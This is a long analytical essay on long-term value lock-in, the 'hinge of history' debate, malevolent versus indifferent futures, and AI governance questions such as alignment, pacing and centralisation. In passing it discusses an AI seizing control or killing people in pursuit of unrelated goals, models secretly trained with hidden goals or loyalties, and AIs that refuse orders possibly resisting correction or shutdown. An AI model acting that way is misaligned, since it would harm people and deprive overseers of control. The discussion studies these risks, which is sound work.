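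A stored mind also has to apply old instructions to a world the order's founders never imagined. Suppose a constitution protects "citizens", and five hundred years later someone asks whether a copied human mind counts as one. To decide, the original AI would have to learn five centuries of history, and its answer might depend on who summarized that history for it. A mistake wouldn't necessarily end the order. The same machines could stay in charge for another ten thousand years while enforcing something the founders would have hated. Faulty interpretation is therefore a bigger threat to the lock-in of values than to the lock-in of rulers or institutions.

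In another essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why some systems are easy to renew and others aren't. An owner can keep a car running indefinitely by replacing worn parts. A firm adapts by changing how its many parts relate to each other, and afterwards nobody can simply swap an old part for a new one. Resetting an AI judge is like replacing a car part, but the government around it would be more like the firm. After three hundred years of new laws and databases, the original judge might no longer understand the system it was supposed to control.

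Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* extends this worry to a world order. Hanson notes that innovation falls sharply in industries with very few firms, and that empires rise and then decline. But many decaying firms and empires ended when something better replaced them, so a world order without competitors could decay for a very long time before it fell.

An institution could avoid most of these problems by preventing change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could ban philosophical arguments that unsettled its AI systems, or even stop technological progress. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because that is possible even with complete stagnation. But stagnation would be a great loss, and a society that had stopped learning would be worse at handling surprises.

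### Rulers who change their minds

People in control of a stable order might choose to end it. A dictator could give up power or reconsider their values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders couldn't later change. Perhaps everyone who reflects for long enough ends up with similar values, in which case only institutions that avoided reflection could keep different ones.

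Even if most rulers prefer to keep their options open, a single ruler who wants permanence may be enough to make a world order permanent. Suppose each year brings a 0.1% chance that somebody does this, and nobody can undo it afterwards. The chance that it has happened is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand.

Rulers might also make themselves unable to change their minds. MacAskill imagines future technology that lets people choose their own beliefs precisely, which a religious zealot could use to become unable to doubt. Others, under social pressure, might make themselves unable to hold a view everyone around them finds abhorrent, to show that they never could.

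Some leaders are already interested in ruling for longer. Prospect reports that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have discussed immortality, with Putin suggesting organ transplants. Xi has also ended the term limits that Deng Xiaoping introduced to make successions orderly.

### Space, disasters and aliens

A single world order could send out every space expedition with the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also giving the expeditions rules for settling any differences when two groups meet again. If independent groups leave before such an order forms, the division between them could become permanent.

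MacAskill thinks this could happen quite soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the rules for dividing them up would matter for as long as they kept them.

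Natural disasters seem a minor threat over a few millennia. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. That is roughly one in a million per year, which is the rate in the last row of the table above. The risk to an order run by machines could be lower still, because asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight with dust, and machines with nuclear power don't need sunlight.

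Hanson points out that any order from Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise secure order. This is a good objection to the claim that an order could last forever, but it has little bearing on the next ten thousand years.

A more immediate danger might be a cyberattack. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about deliberate attacks is whether a hack could cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world that it couldn't cause in a divided one. Thousands of copies on every continent provide little protection if they all have the same security flaw.

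Shared flaws and outdated instructions seem the strongest of these objections. They make it doubtful that anyone could preserve a detailed set of values for a million years. They cast less doubt on whether a simple aim, such as keeping one group in power, could last a thousand years.

### Partial persistence

MacAskill argues for persistent path-dependence, a weaker claim than permanent lock-in. For an event to matter in the very long run, he requires that it could easily have gone another way, that its effects last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that they predictably change how good the future is. Effects can meet the second condition even if they will probably be short-lived. If a constitution has a 10% chance of lasting a million years and otherwise disappears within a century, its expected lifespan is about 100,000 years.

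A world order can also have lasting effects without surviving intact. MacAskill thinks that if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, it could still matter which country it was, even if its system of government later changed beyond recognition. He also thinks some of the American founders' values might survive for an extremely long time if AI systems ended up enforcing institutions based on them.

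This does not require a world government. A single country could use machines to enforce its constitution, and two countries could enforce a treaty with machines that both had inspected. Forethought notes that such a treaty could stay in force even if both sides came to regret it.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by about a third. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. For example, if the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with equal chances now, this reduction would move the odds to about 79–21 in one direction or the other by 2100, which is a large shift but leaves a lot undecided.

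This claim is much easier to believe than a trillion years of stability, because most of the objections above don't refute it. Even if an order drifts or its constitution is misread, it can still leave the world different from how it would otherwise have been. Predictability is the harder condition to meet, and whether people now can steer what persists is a further question.

### What a good order should make permanent

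Even well-intentioned people could do great harm by locking in their values. A society that did so in 1700 would probably have preserved slavery. MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses risks making errors permanent before anyone has noticed them. He also suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations not inheriting all their parents' views, and that this progress could stop if people designed their successors.

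But if a society leaves everything open, someone else could lock in something terrible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox: a society may have to make a few institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an order that can be changed only through approved means, such as voting or moral reflection.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for the documents that tell a country's AI models how to behave. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while the public could keep revising the rest. The text needs to be stable enough to guide the models but flexible enough to keep representing the society as it changes.

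The best candidates for permanence are probably rules that would do little harm if they turned out to be mistaken. A ban on engineered plagues is a good example, because it would deprive future people of almost nothing. A permanent definition of the good life would be riskier, because they could lose nearly everything if it were wrong. Even the ban could allow for repeal, for example by a large majority in two votes held twenty years apart.

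Hanson objects that any power strong enough to protect open debate everywhere, or to stop one country from dominating the rest, is also strong enough to impose its own values. He thinks MacAskill underestimates this. As with bans on dangerous weapons, this danger seems a serious problem for any plan that relies on a central enforcer, even one that enforces only a few good rules.

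## Whether people now have unusual influence over the far future

A world order could last for millennia even if nobody alive today had much say in what it would be like. The claim that present choices shape the far future rests on four premises:

1. Some lasting feature of the world may become fixed soon, such as who rules, which values prevail or whether humanity survives.
2. More than one outcome is possible.
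3. What people do now changes how likely each outcome is.
4. People can tell which actions make the better outcomes more likely.

All four have to hold. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by using a given amount of money or time directly, instead of investing it for later.

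### Parfit's and Ord's case for special danger

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present the "hinge of history". He argued that people had gained the power to transform their surroundings and themselves, but all still lived on one planet. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan had described a similar "time of perils", which starts when a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself. It ends when the civilisation learns to limit the danger, if it survives that long.

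In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, is about one in six. He attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI, and estimates that the risk from human activity is more than a thousand times the risk from nature.

Ord's figures are judgments. MacAskill points out that high risk today gives people influence over the far future only if they can reduce it and the risk later declines. If it stays high, there won't be much of a future to protect.

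Lock-in is another way the present could have unusual influence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued that the first superintelligence might gain control of the world and keep it. If it did, its goals would determine what happens to everything within its reach, and no later moment could matter as much.

### The odds against living at the hinge

MacAskill's main objection is that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for people now to have unusual influence over the far future. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who ever lives. A Scot with no other evidence should put their chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If people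 settle even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, the chance could be one in a million trillion.

Only strong evidence can overcome low odds. The Bayes factor measures that strength as how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be millions of times stronger than the evidence from such a trial.

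He also suspects that people easily convince themselves that their own time is special. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify the known world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, quantifies this suspicion. Suppose that one in every hundred ordinary centuries looks like the most influential one to the people living in it. The century that really is the most influential can then be at most 100 times as likely to look that way as an ordinary one, so if the odds for this century start at one in 100,000, its appearance raises them only to about one in a thousand.

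### Replies to the low prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's calculation takes humanity's survival for granted, although Parfit's concern was that humanity might not survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million more follow. If this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one left. The probability that it is the most influential one left is therefore just over 10%, not the one in 900,000 suggested by the expected number of centuries.

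The correction is right, but it helps Parfit less than it seems to. Almost all of the 10% comes from futures with no later centuries to compare with this one. MacAskill's low odds still apply to the claim that this century is both the most influential and followed by a vast future.

Ord proposed starting from a different prior, the Jeffreys prior, which gives early people better odds of being the most influential. MacAskill replied that the result depends heavily on whom one counts, and that the same method would have placed the most influential people in the past. He prefers to treat being early as evidence, and accepts that some of this evidence is strong.

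The best argument that people now have unusual influence over the far future concerns economic growth. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10^19 times today's total output. Growth near the present rate therefore has to end fairly soon. The most influential century may well fall within this period of fast growth, because people discover dangerous or decisive technologies faster during it. If there is a 10% chance that it does, and the period lasts 10,000 years, each century in the period has on average a 0.1% chance of being the most influential. If the period lasts only five centuries, the average chance is 2%. An intelligence explosion that used up most of the possible growth within decades would push this century's chance towards 10%.

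There are also few early people. Everyone now lives on one planet, where a message can reach anyone almost at once and a billion dollars is a noticeable share of all resources. A civilisation spread over thousands of stars would be much harder for anyone to influence. MacAskill thinks this should change people's minds considerably, but he adds that humanity may stay in the solar system for many thousands of years. The same argument would then apply to people living in the year 4000.

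The low prior is a good reason to distrust a confident claim that this is the single most important century, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the next few centuries matter unusually much. Most of the practical conclusions depend only on the second claim.

### Acting now or saving for later

MacAskill also argues that people's influence over the future has grown with their knowledge, and that knowledge will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had moral views that would horrify most people now. Anyone in 1600 who wanted to help the far future would have done better to leave their money to later generations. People today may be in the same position. Waiting also gives invested money time to grow, by about 17,000-fold over 200 years at a 5% real return.

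Mogensen finds the distinction between direct action and investment unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count founding a religion with lasting values as direct action.

A larger problem is that savings are useful only while later people can still change the outcome. If a dollar does the same amount of good no matter when someone spends it, a 5% annual return is worth waiting for unless the yearly chance of losing the opportunity is about 5% or higher. A 5% yearly chance amounts to a roughly even chance of losing it within 14 years. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to settle everything by the late 2030s should therefore spend now, but expecting lock-in a century from now is a reason to save.

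### Whether effects wash out

Even an action that works may make no difference after a few centuries. Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing $1 million spent on public health work that yields 10,000 years of healthy life with $1 million spent on work that aims to raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

Later events can cancel the second benefit. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. In either case, it no longer matters what people did with the money. If humanity stays on Earth, the benefit over the very long run is roughly:

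benefit = p × v / r

Here p is the increase in the probability of survival, v is the value of civilisation per year, and r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference.

Tarsney chooses cautious values. He assumes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that increase, which makes p about 2 in 100 trillion. With v at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, p × v is 0.00012. The difference would then have to last about 83 million years on average to match the public health work.

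| Assumptions | Long-term spending wins if cancelling events come less often than |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, cautious values | Once in 83 million years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, p is one in 10 billion and v is 100 times larger | Once in 170 years |
| Humanity settles other stars, cautious values | Once in 7,400 years |

Settling space matters so much because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time.

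Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also accounts for uncertainty about it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. The long-term spending is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health work. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and p is also tiny. Tarsney concludes that the case holds for people who simply maximise expected value, but may not hold for people who refuse to let minuscule probabilities decide what they do.

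That worry depends partly on how conservative the chosen value of p is. One estimate Tarsney cites implies that $1 million could reduce the risk by one in 10 million, which is 5 million times p.

### Why high risk can lower the stakes

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, contrary to what most people would assume, reducing a danger often doesn't matter more when the danger is greater, because a civilisation that faces high risk in every century won't last long even if it survives this one.

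Suppose each century is worth v and the risk of extinction is always 20% per century. A civilisation that survives this century can expect a total value of 5v, including this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk is always 2% per century, survival is worth 50v, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only about 0.56v if the risk starts at 20%.

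The result changes if the danger is temporary. The table shows the gain, in centuries' worth of value, from cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

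People who think the present is very dangerous therefore need a reason to expect safety soon, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how. Settling Mars would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. Political unity would help, since a world government would care about everyone's safety. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so Thorstad thinks unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to them.

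Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI puts civilisation under a singleton, a single agency that can manage the risks. If one formed within two centuries and kept the risk at 0.01% per century, the bottom left figure of 160 would apply. Even a 1% chance of this would be worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times the value of the same cut in risk if the danger never ended. Thorstad's models are therefore a good objection to people who are sure the risk will stay high, but a much weaker one to people who are unsure. The models also measure only how long civilisation lasts, although a long future under a cruel singleton might be worse than no future.

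### Knowing which actions help

The fourth premise may be the hardest to satisfy. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of an action. An example of the first is helping an old woman across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds and so changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of those children's descendants might be a dictator, but not helping is just as likely to lead to a dictator, so these possibilities cancel out when someone decides whether to help.

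Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, but it also affects the size of the population and perhaps how much people demand of their own governments. There are real arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad. The arguments on each side are of different kinds, so they don't cancel out, and there is no obvious way to weigh them. Slowing down the leading AI company looks like another such case, because it might give people time to make AI safer or let a more reckless rival win.

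One answer is that people should settle on their best estimates and act on them. Greaves explores the alternative that a reasonable person may have a range of estimates. Suppose an action's estimated effect on the chance of a good future ranges from minus one to plus two in a million. A permissive rule rejects an option only if another is better on every estimate, so both acting and doing nothing are acceptable. A strict rule rejects an option if another is better on any estimate, so neither is acceptable. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

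People may be changing the far future all the time without knowing how. This cluelessness casts doubt on whether they can use their influence well, not on whether they have it. The doubt is greater for some uses than for others. For example, it is easier to be confident that a plague that kills everyone would be bad than that a particular constitution would still be good in ten thousand years.

### Extinction, values and open options

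People could affect the far future by preventing extinction, changing which values prevail, or keeping options open for later generations. Philosophers often call lasting changes in prevailing values "trajectory changes". Someone who expects lock-in soon would weigh these three aims differently from someone who expects all civilisations to end up with the same values.

Tarsney suspects that the effects of changing values or institutions usually fade faster than those of preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform or would have made it anyway. Suppose an action raises the chance of better values by one in a thousand. If there is a 1% chance each year that something cancels the difference, the difference lasts a century on average, and the action adds an expected tenth of a year under the better values. If AI instead locks in the winning values early by enforcing them, and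 the yearly chance falls to one in a million, the same action adds an expected thousand years, which is 10,000 times as much.

Inevitable convergence has the opposite effect. If every civilisation reaches the same values within about 500 years, whatever its starting point, the action is worth at most half a year. Preventing extinction keeps its importance, provided the shared values are good and no other species would have replaced humanity.

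Convergence might happen only if people stay free to argue and change their minds. In that case, the main danger is that someone fixes their own values first, and keeping options open matters most. On MacAskill's figures for the value of better information, if people now have a 60% chance of deciding correctly and later people would have an 80% chance, it is worth giving up as much as a fifth of what is at stake to let later people decide. But if there is more than a 25% chance that somebody takes the decision away from them and gets it wrong, waiting is worse than deciding now.

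### What the conclusion assumes about future people

Whether this influence should guide what people do depends on moral assumptions, including that a life doesn't matter less just because it comes later. If people discount future welfare by 1% a year, the far future hardly matters, because a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today.

The case for preventing extinction usually also assumes that adding a happy life makes the world better, and that future lives will be good on the whole. Someone who doesn't think creating extra happy people is good still has strong reasons to prevent extinction, because everyone alive at the time would die. But for them, the trillions of people who might have lived later don't add to the case.

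The case for changing which values prevail rests on a weaker assumption, that it is better if whoever exists lives well rather than badly. Even this assumption can't be justified by benefits to particular people, because almost any large policy change also changes who is born. It therefore requires that one future can be better than another even if no individual is better off in it.

Tarsney's calculations assume that what matters is total welfare and that people should maximise its expected value. A person can reject both assumptions and still think it wrong to leave a tyranny to people in the year 3000. Whether people now have unusual influence over the far future does not depend on either assumption, since a dictator who cares nothing for future generations might still determine how they live.

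## What separates good outcomes from malevolent ones, and which decisions bear on it

A cruel dictator is only one way the long-run future could go wrong. Outcomes fall into four kinds, depending on what the people or machines in charge want.

| Kind of outcome | Invented example | What those in charge want |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Many societies flourish side by side, and people and artificial minds can leave the ones they dislike | Something close to what is best |
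| Mediocre through moral error | A rich and peaceful world permanently bans the creation of new kinds of happy mind, because its founders wrongly thought such lives had no value | What they mistakenly think is best |
| Indifferent | An AI covers the Earth with computers, and people die because they are in the way | Something unrelated to anyone's welfare |
| Malevolent | An ageless ruler keeps copies of old enemies' minds running in order to punish them | Somebody's suffering |

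People can cause great suffering without malevolence. They slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), and hardly anyone involved wants the birds to suffer. But malevolence is harder to correct, because someone who wants the harm would make sacrifices to preserve it. Mistaken people may change their minds when they learn more, and indifferent people may agree to avoid the harm if they have to give up little.

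### Malevolent people and power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) calls people malevolent if they score very highly on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others with no regard for morality), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). The traits tend to occur together. Mild forms are common, but few people would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to stay in power.

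Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably belong in this group. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders, because narcissists and Machiavellians tend to be obsessed with power and are good at manipulating people who could give it to them. Revolutions and other political instability probably help them too.

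The most dangerous malevolent people may be the hardest to spot. The usual checklist for psychopathy covers two groups of traits, one including cruelty and lack of guilt, the other including impulsiveness and sudden anger. People with only the first group can plan patiently and hide these traits. They seldom end up in prison or therapy, where psychologists would study them.

The historical evidence has weaknesses. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and extremist ideologies or political chaos might explain the same atrocities. Althaus and Baumann say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders make wars and extremism more likely. But leaders' personalities seem to matter somewhat. Althaus and Baumann cite a finding that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They also point to rulers such as Juan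 Carlos I of Spain, who came to power in an autocratic regime and used that power relatively well.

Advanced AI could remove two limits on malevolent leaders, their need for helpers and their own deaths. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Stalin with obedient AI and a mind that runs on a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and the same technology might let him create suffering on a scale no past tyrant could. Malevolent leaders could also cause an indifferent outcome by accident. Psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking, so a psychopath in charge of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warnings that the system had the wrong goals.

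An AI system might also come to behave malevolently without any human wanting it to. Psychopathy and sadism evolved in some people, presumably because they were useful in some situations. Training that makes AI systems compete with each other might reward similar behaviour.

### Why malevolent outcomes are probably less likely than indifferent ones

Very few of the goals an AI could acquire by accident involve hurting people for its own sake. Malevolent people are also a small minority. If they are 1% of the population but ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, about 9% of leaders would be malevolent, which is worrying if the world has only one ruler. If 15 independently chosen leaders decided by majority vote, the chance of a malevolent majority would be less than one in 50,000. In practice the chance would be higher, because leaders often choose their own colleagues.

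Malevolent outcomes matter even if they are unlikely, because they could be much worse than extinction. Someone who gives an indifferent outcome a 20% chance and a malevolent one a 1% chance should worry about them equally if the malevolent one would be twenty times as bad.

Threats could also lead an agency that doesn't care about suffering to cause as much of it as a sadist would. The agency could threaten to create a great deal of suffering unless others hand over resources, then carry out the threat if they refuse. Forethought thinks that even a small share of future resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value, because on many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones.

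Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is to develop tests for malevolence that candidates for powerful positions can't cheat. A clever person can lie on existing questionnaires. If a future test caught 90% of malevolent candidates and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would cut the share of malevolent leaders in the example from 9% to about 1%, but more than a third of the people it excluded would not be malevolent. A government could also misuse the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

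No existing test reliably identifies malevolent leaders, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* describes fewer high-impact opportunities for reducing this risk than for working on the organization's top-priority problems. For now, elections and the separation of powers are probably better protection, partly because they also restrain leaders whom no test would catch.

### Whether a very good future is a narrow target

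In their essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the future could fall far short of its potential even without a catastrophe or malevolent actors. In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. These might include how well people treat artificial minds and how well they use the resources of other stars. The product is near zero if any one factor is, and even if ten factors each reach 80% of their maximum, the future is worth only about 11% of the best one.

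*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a model that multiplies factors between zero and one can never produce a negative result, although it is easy to imagine futures worse than nothing. This is a serious omission for anyone comparing mediocre outcomes with malevolent ones, because the model can show how much value is lost through a mistake but not how bad deliberate cruelty would be.

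A low score can also sound worse than it is. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that today's world with all the pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the best future's value, even though most people would be delighted to live there.

One objection is that people could reach a good future even if it is a narrow target, because they can aim for it. Few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. With superintelligent advisers to correct their factual and logical mistakes, people might converge on the right values and then act on them.

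Forethought doubts this. People already agree that health and wealth are important, but both are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may end when people are rich enough to pursue what they value for its own sake. Differences in values that matter little now could then lead them to want very different futures. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

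Forethought also considers whether there are moral facts. If there are, they may seem so strange that people wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would reach the same moral views. Today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year, so great wealth may not make people more generous.

Trade looks more promising than agreement. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar society, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want. Trade works much less well if several groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose, and threats could also ruin it.

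Trade also depends on who has something to trade with. If one person in a thousand would come to hold the right values, the chance that a ruling group includes such a person is about 1% for a group of ten and 63% for a group of a thousand. Concentrated power therefore makes moral error more likely to be permanent, even if the rulers are kind.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Nobody can check these figures, and they depend on what one thinks is valuable. The case for sharing power and preventing threats is stronger because it holds under many moral views.

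### Alignment, and whom AI systems obey

Alignment research mainly reduces the chance of an indifferent outcome, but it can make a malevolent one more likely by giving cruel people AI that does what they want. The table assumes that one AI system ends up in control and that whoever directs an aligned system has a 10% chance of being malevolent.

| | Before better alignment research | After it halves the chance of misalignment |
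|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals unrelated to human welfare | 50% | 25% |
| Malevolent people direct the AI | 5% | 7.5% |
| Other people direct the AI | 45% | 67.5% |

Most people would take this trade. It also shows why alignment research needs to go together with limits on who can give the orders.

There is plenty of evidence that the problem is real, but no agreed way to measure how much a given piece of research lowers the risk from a future superintelligence. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm.

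Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

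Developers also decide whether their systems follow every order from their owners or refuse those that are clearly illegal. If the machines that replace soldiers and officials refused to help with a coup, they would restore some of the protection that human soldiers now provide. The main objection is that an AI that refuses orders might also refuse to let people correct it. Designers could reduce this danger by building the system to decline to carry out such orders but never resist being switched off.

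Such rules achieve little if someone has secretly trained the system to serve one person. Some evidence suggests that inspectors can find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could question the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings. This suggests that inspectors need such access, but the study tested only one model, and real conspirators would try harder to hide their work.

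Amodei proposes a law that would make all leading developers give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. To catch secret loyalties, evaluators would have to examine each new model, because an earlier model might have passed its loyalties on to it. They would also need a way to publish their findings without the company's permission. In METR's report on Anthropic, for example, the company redacted much of the most informative evidence. Even then, inspections offer little protection if the government that receives the reports is planning the coup.

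### Slowing down

Slower progress would give alignment researchers and governments more time. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

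On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

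Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's simulation suggests the six-week delay itself will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that the waiting periods apply throughout an intelligence explosion:

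| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period lengthens every cycle of the feedback loop, whereas Anthropic's pretraining delay happens only once. But older models can keep doing research while the newest one waits, which probably explains why the estimated delays aren't longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

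These are the only decisions covered here whose effects anyone has estimated numerically, and the estimates come from a model whose forecasts have recently been wrong. The estimates measure time gained, and whether an extra month makes a good outcome more likely depends on what people do with it. The transfer of 100 employees may therefore matter more than the delay.

The main argument against slowing down is that somebody else will take the lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

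This lead limits what America can do alone. If making AI safe takes an extra six months, American companies might be able to slow down together and still stay ahead. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, they would need China to slow down too. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

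In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might prefer rules that are easier for it to meet than for its rivals. Voluntary delays also last only as long as the company wants them to.

### One project or many

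Merging the leading American developers into a single project would end the race between them. The project could then use some of its lead over China to work on safety. But the merger would also give a few people control of the most powerful AI in the world, with no domestic rival to expose them or refuse to help. Spreading AI among many developers has the opposite effects.

| Arrangement | Pressure to cut corners | Ease of seizing power | Range of values with a say |
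|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Low at home, but high if another country is close behind | High, because few people control it | Narrow |
| Several competing companies | High | Lower, if they can check one another | Wider |
| Several companies under a shared speed limit | Low, if all of them comply | Lower, but whoever enforces the limit gains power | Wider |
| Models that anyone can download | High, and nobody can recall a dangerous model | Low, unless someone has far more chips than everyone else | Widest |

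Whether carelessness or centralised control of AI is the greater danger depends on how hard alignment is. If almost any careful team could align a superintelligence, carelessness is the smaller problem and it makes sense to spread AI widely. If only a project that takes several extra years could do it, spreading AI might lead to a superintelligence that is indifferent to human welfare, whatever its developers intended. People who disagree about centralising AI often disagree about this technical question as well as about politics.

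Spreading power could also make threats more common, because more agencies would have something to threaten with, and it raises the chance that at least one of them is malevolent.

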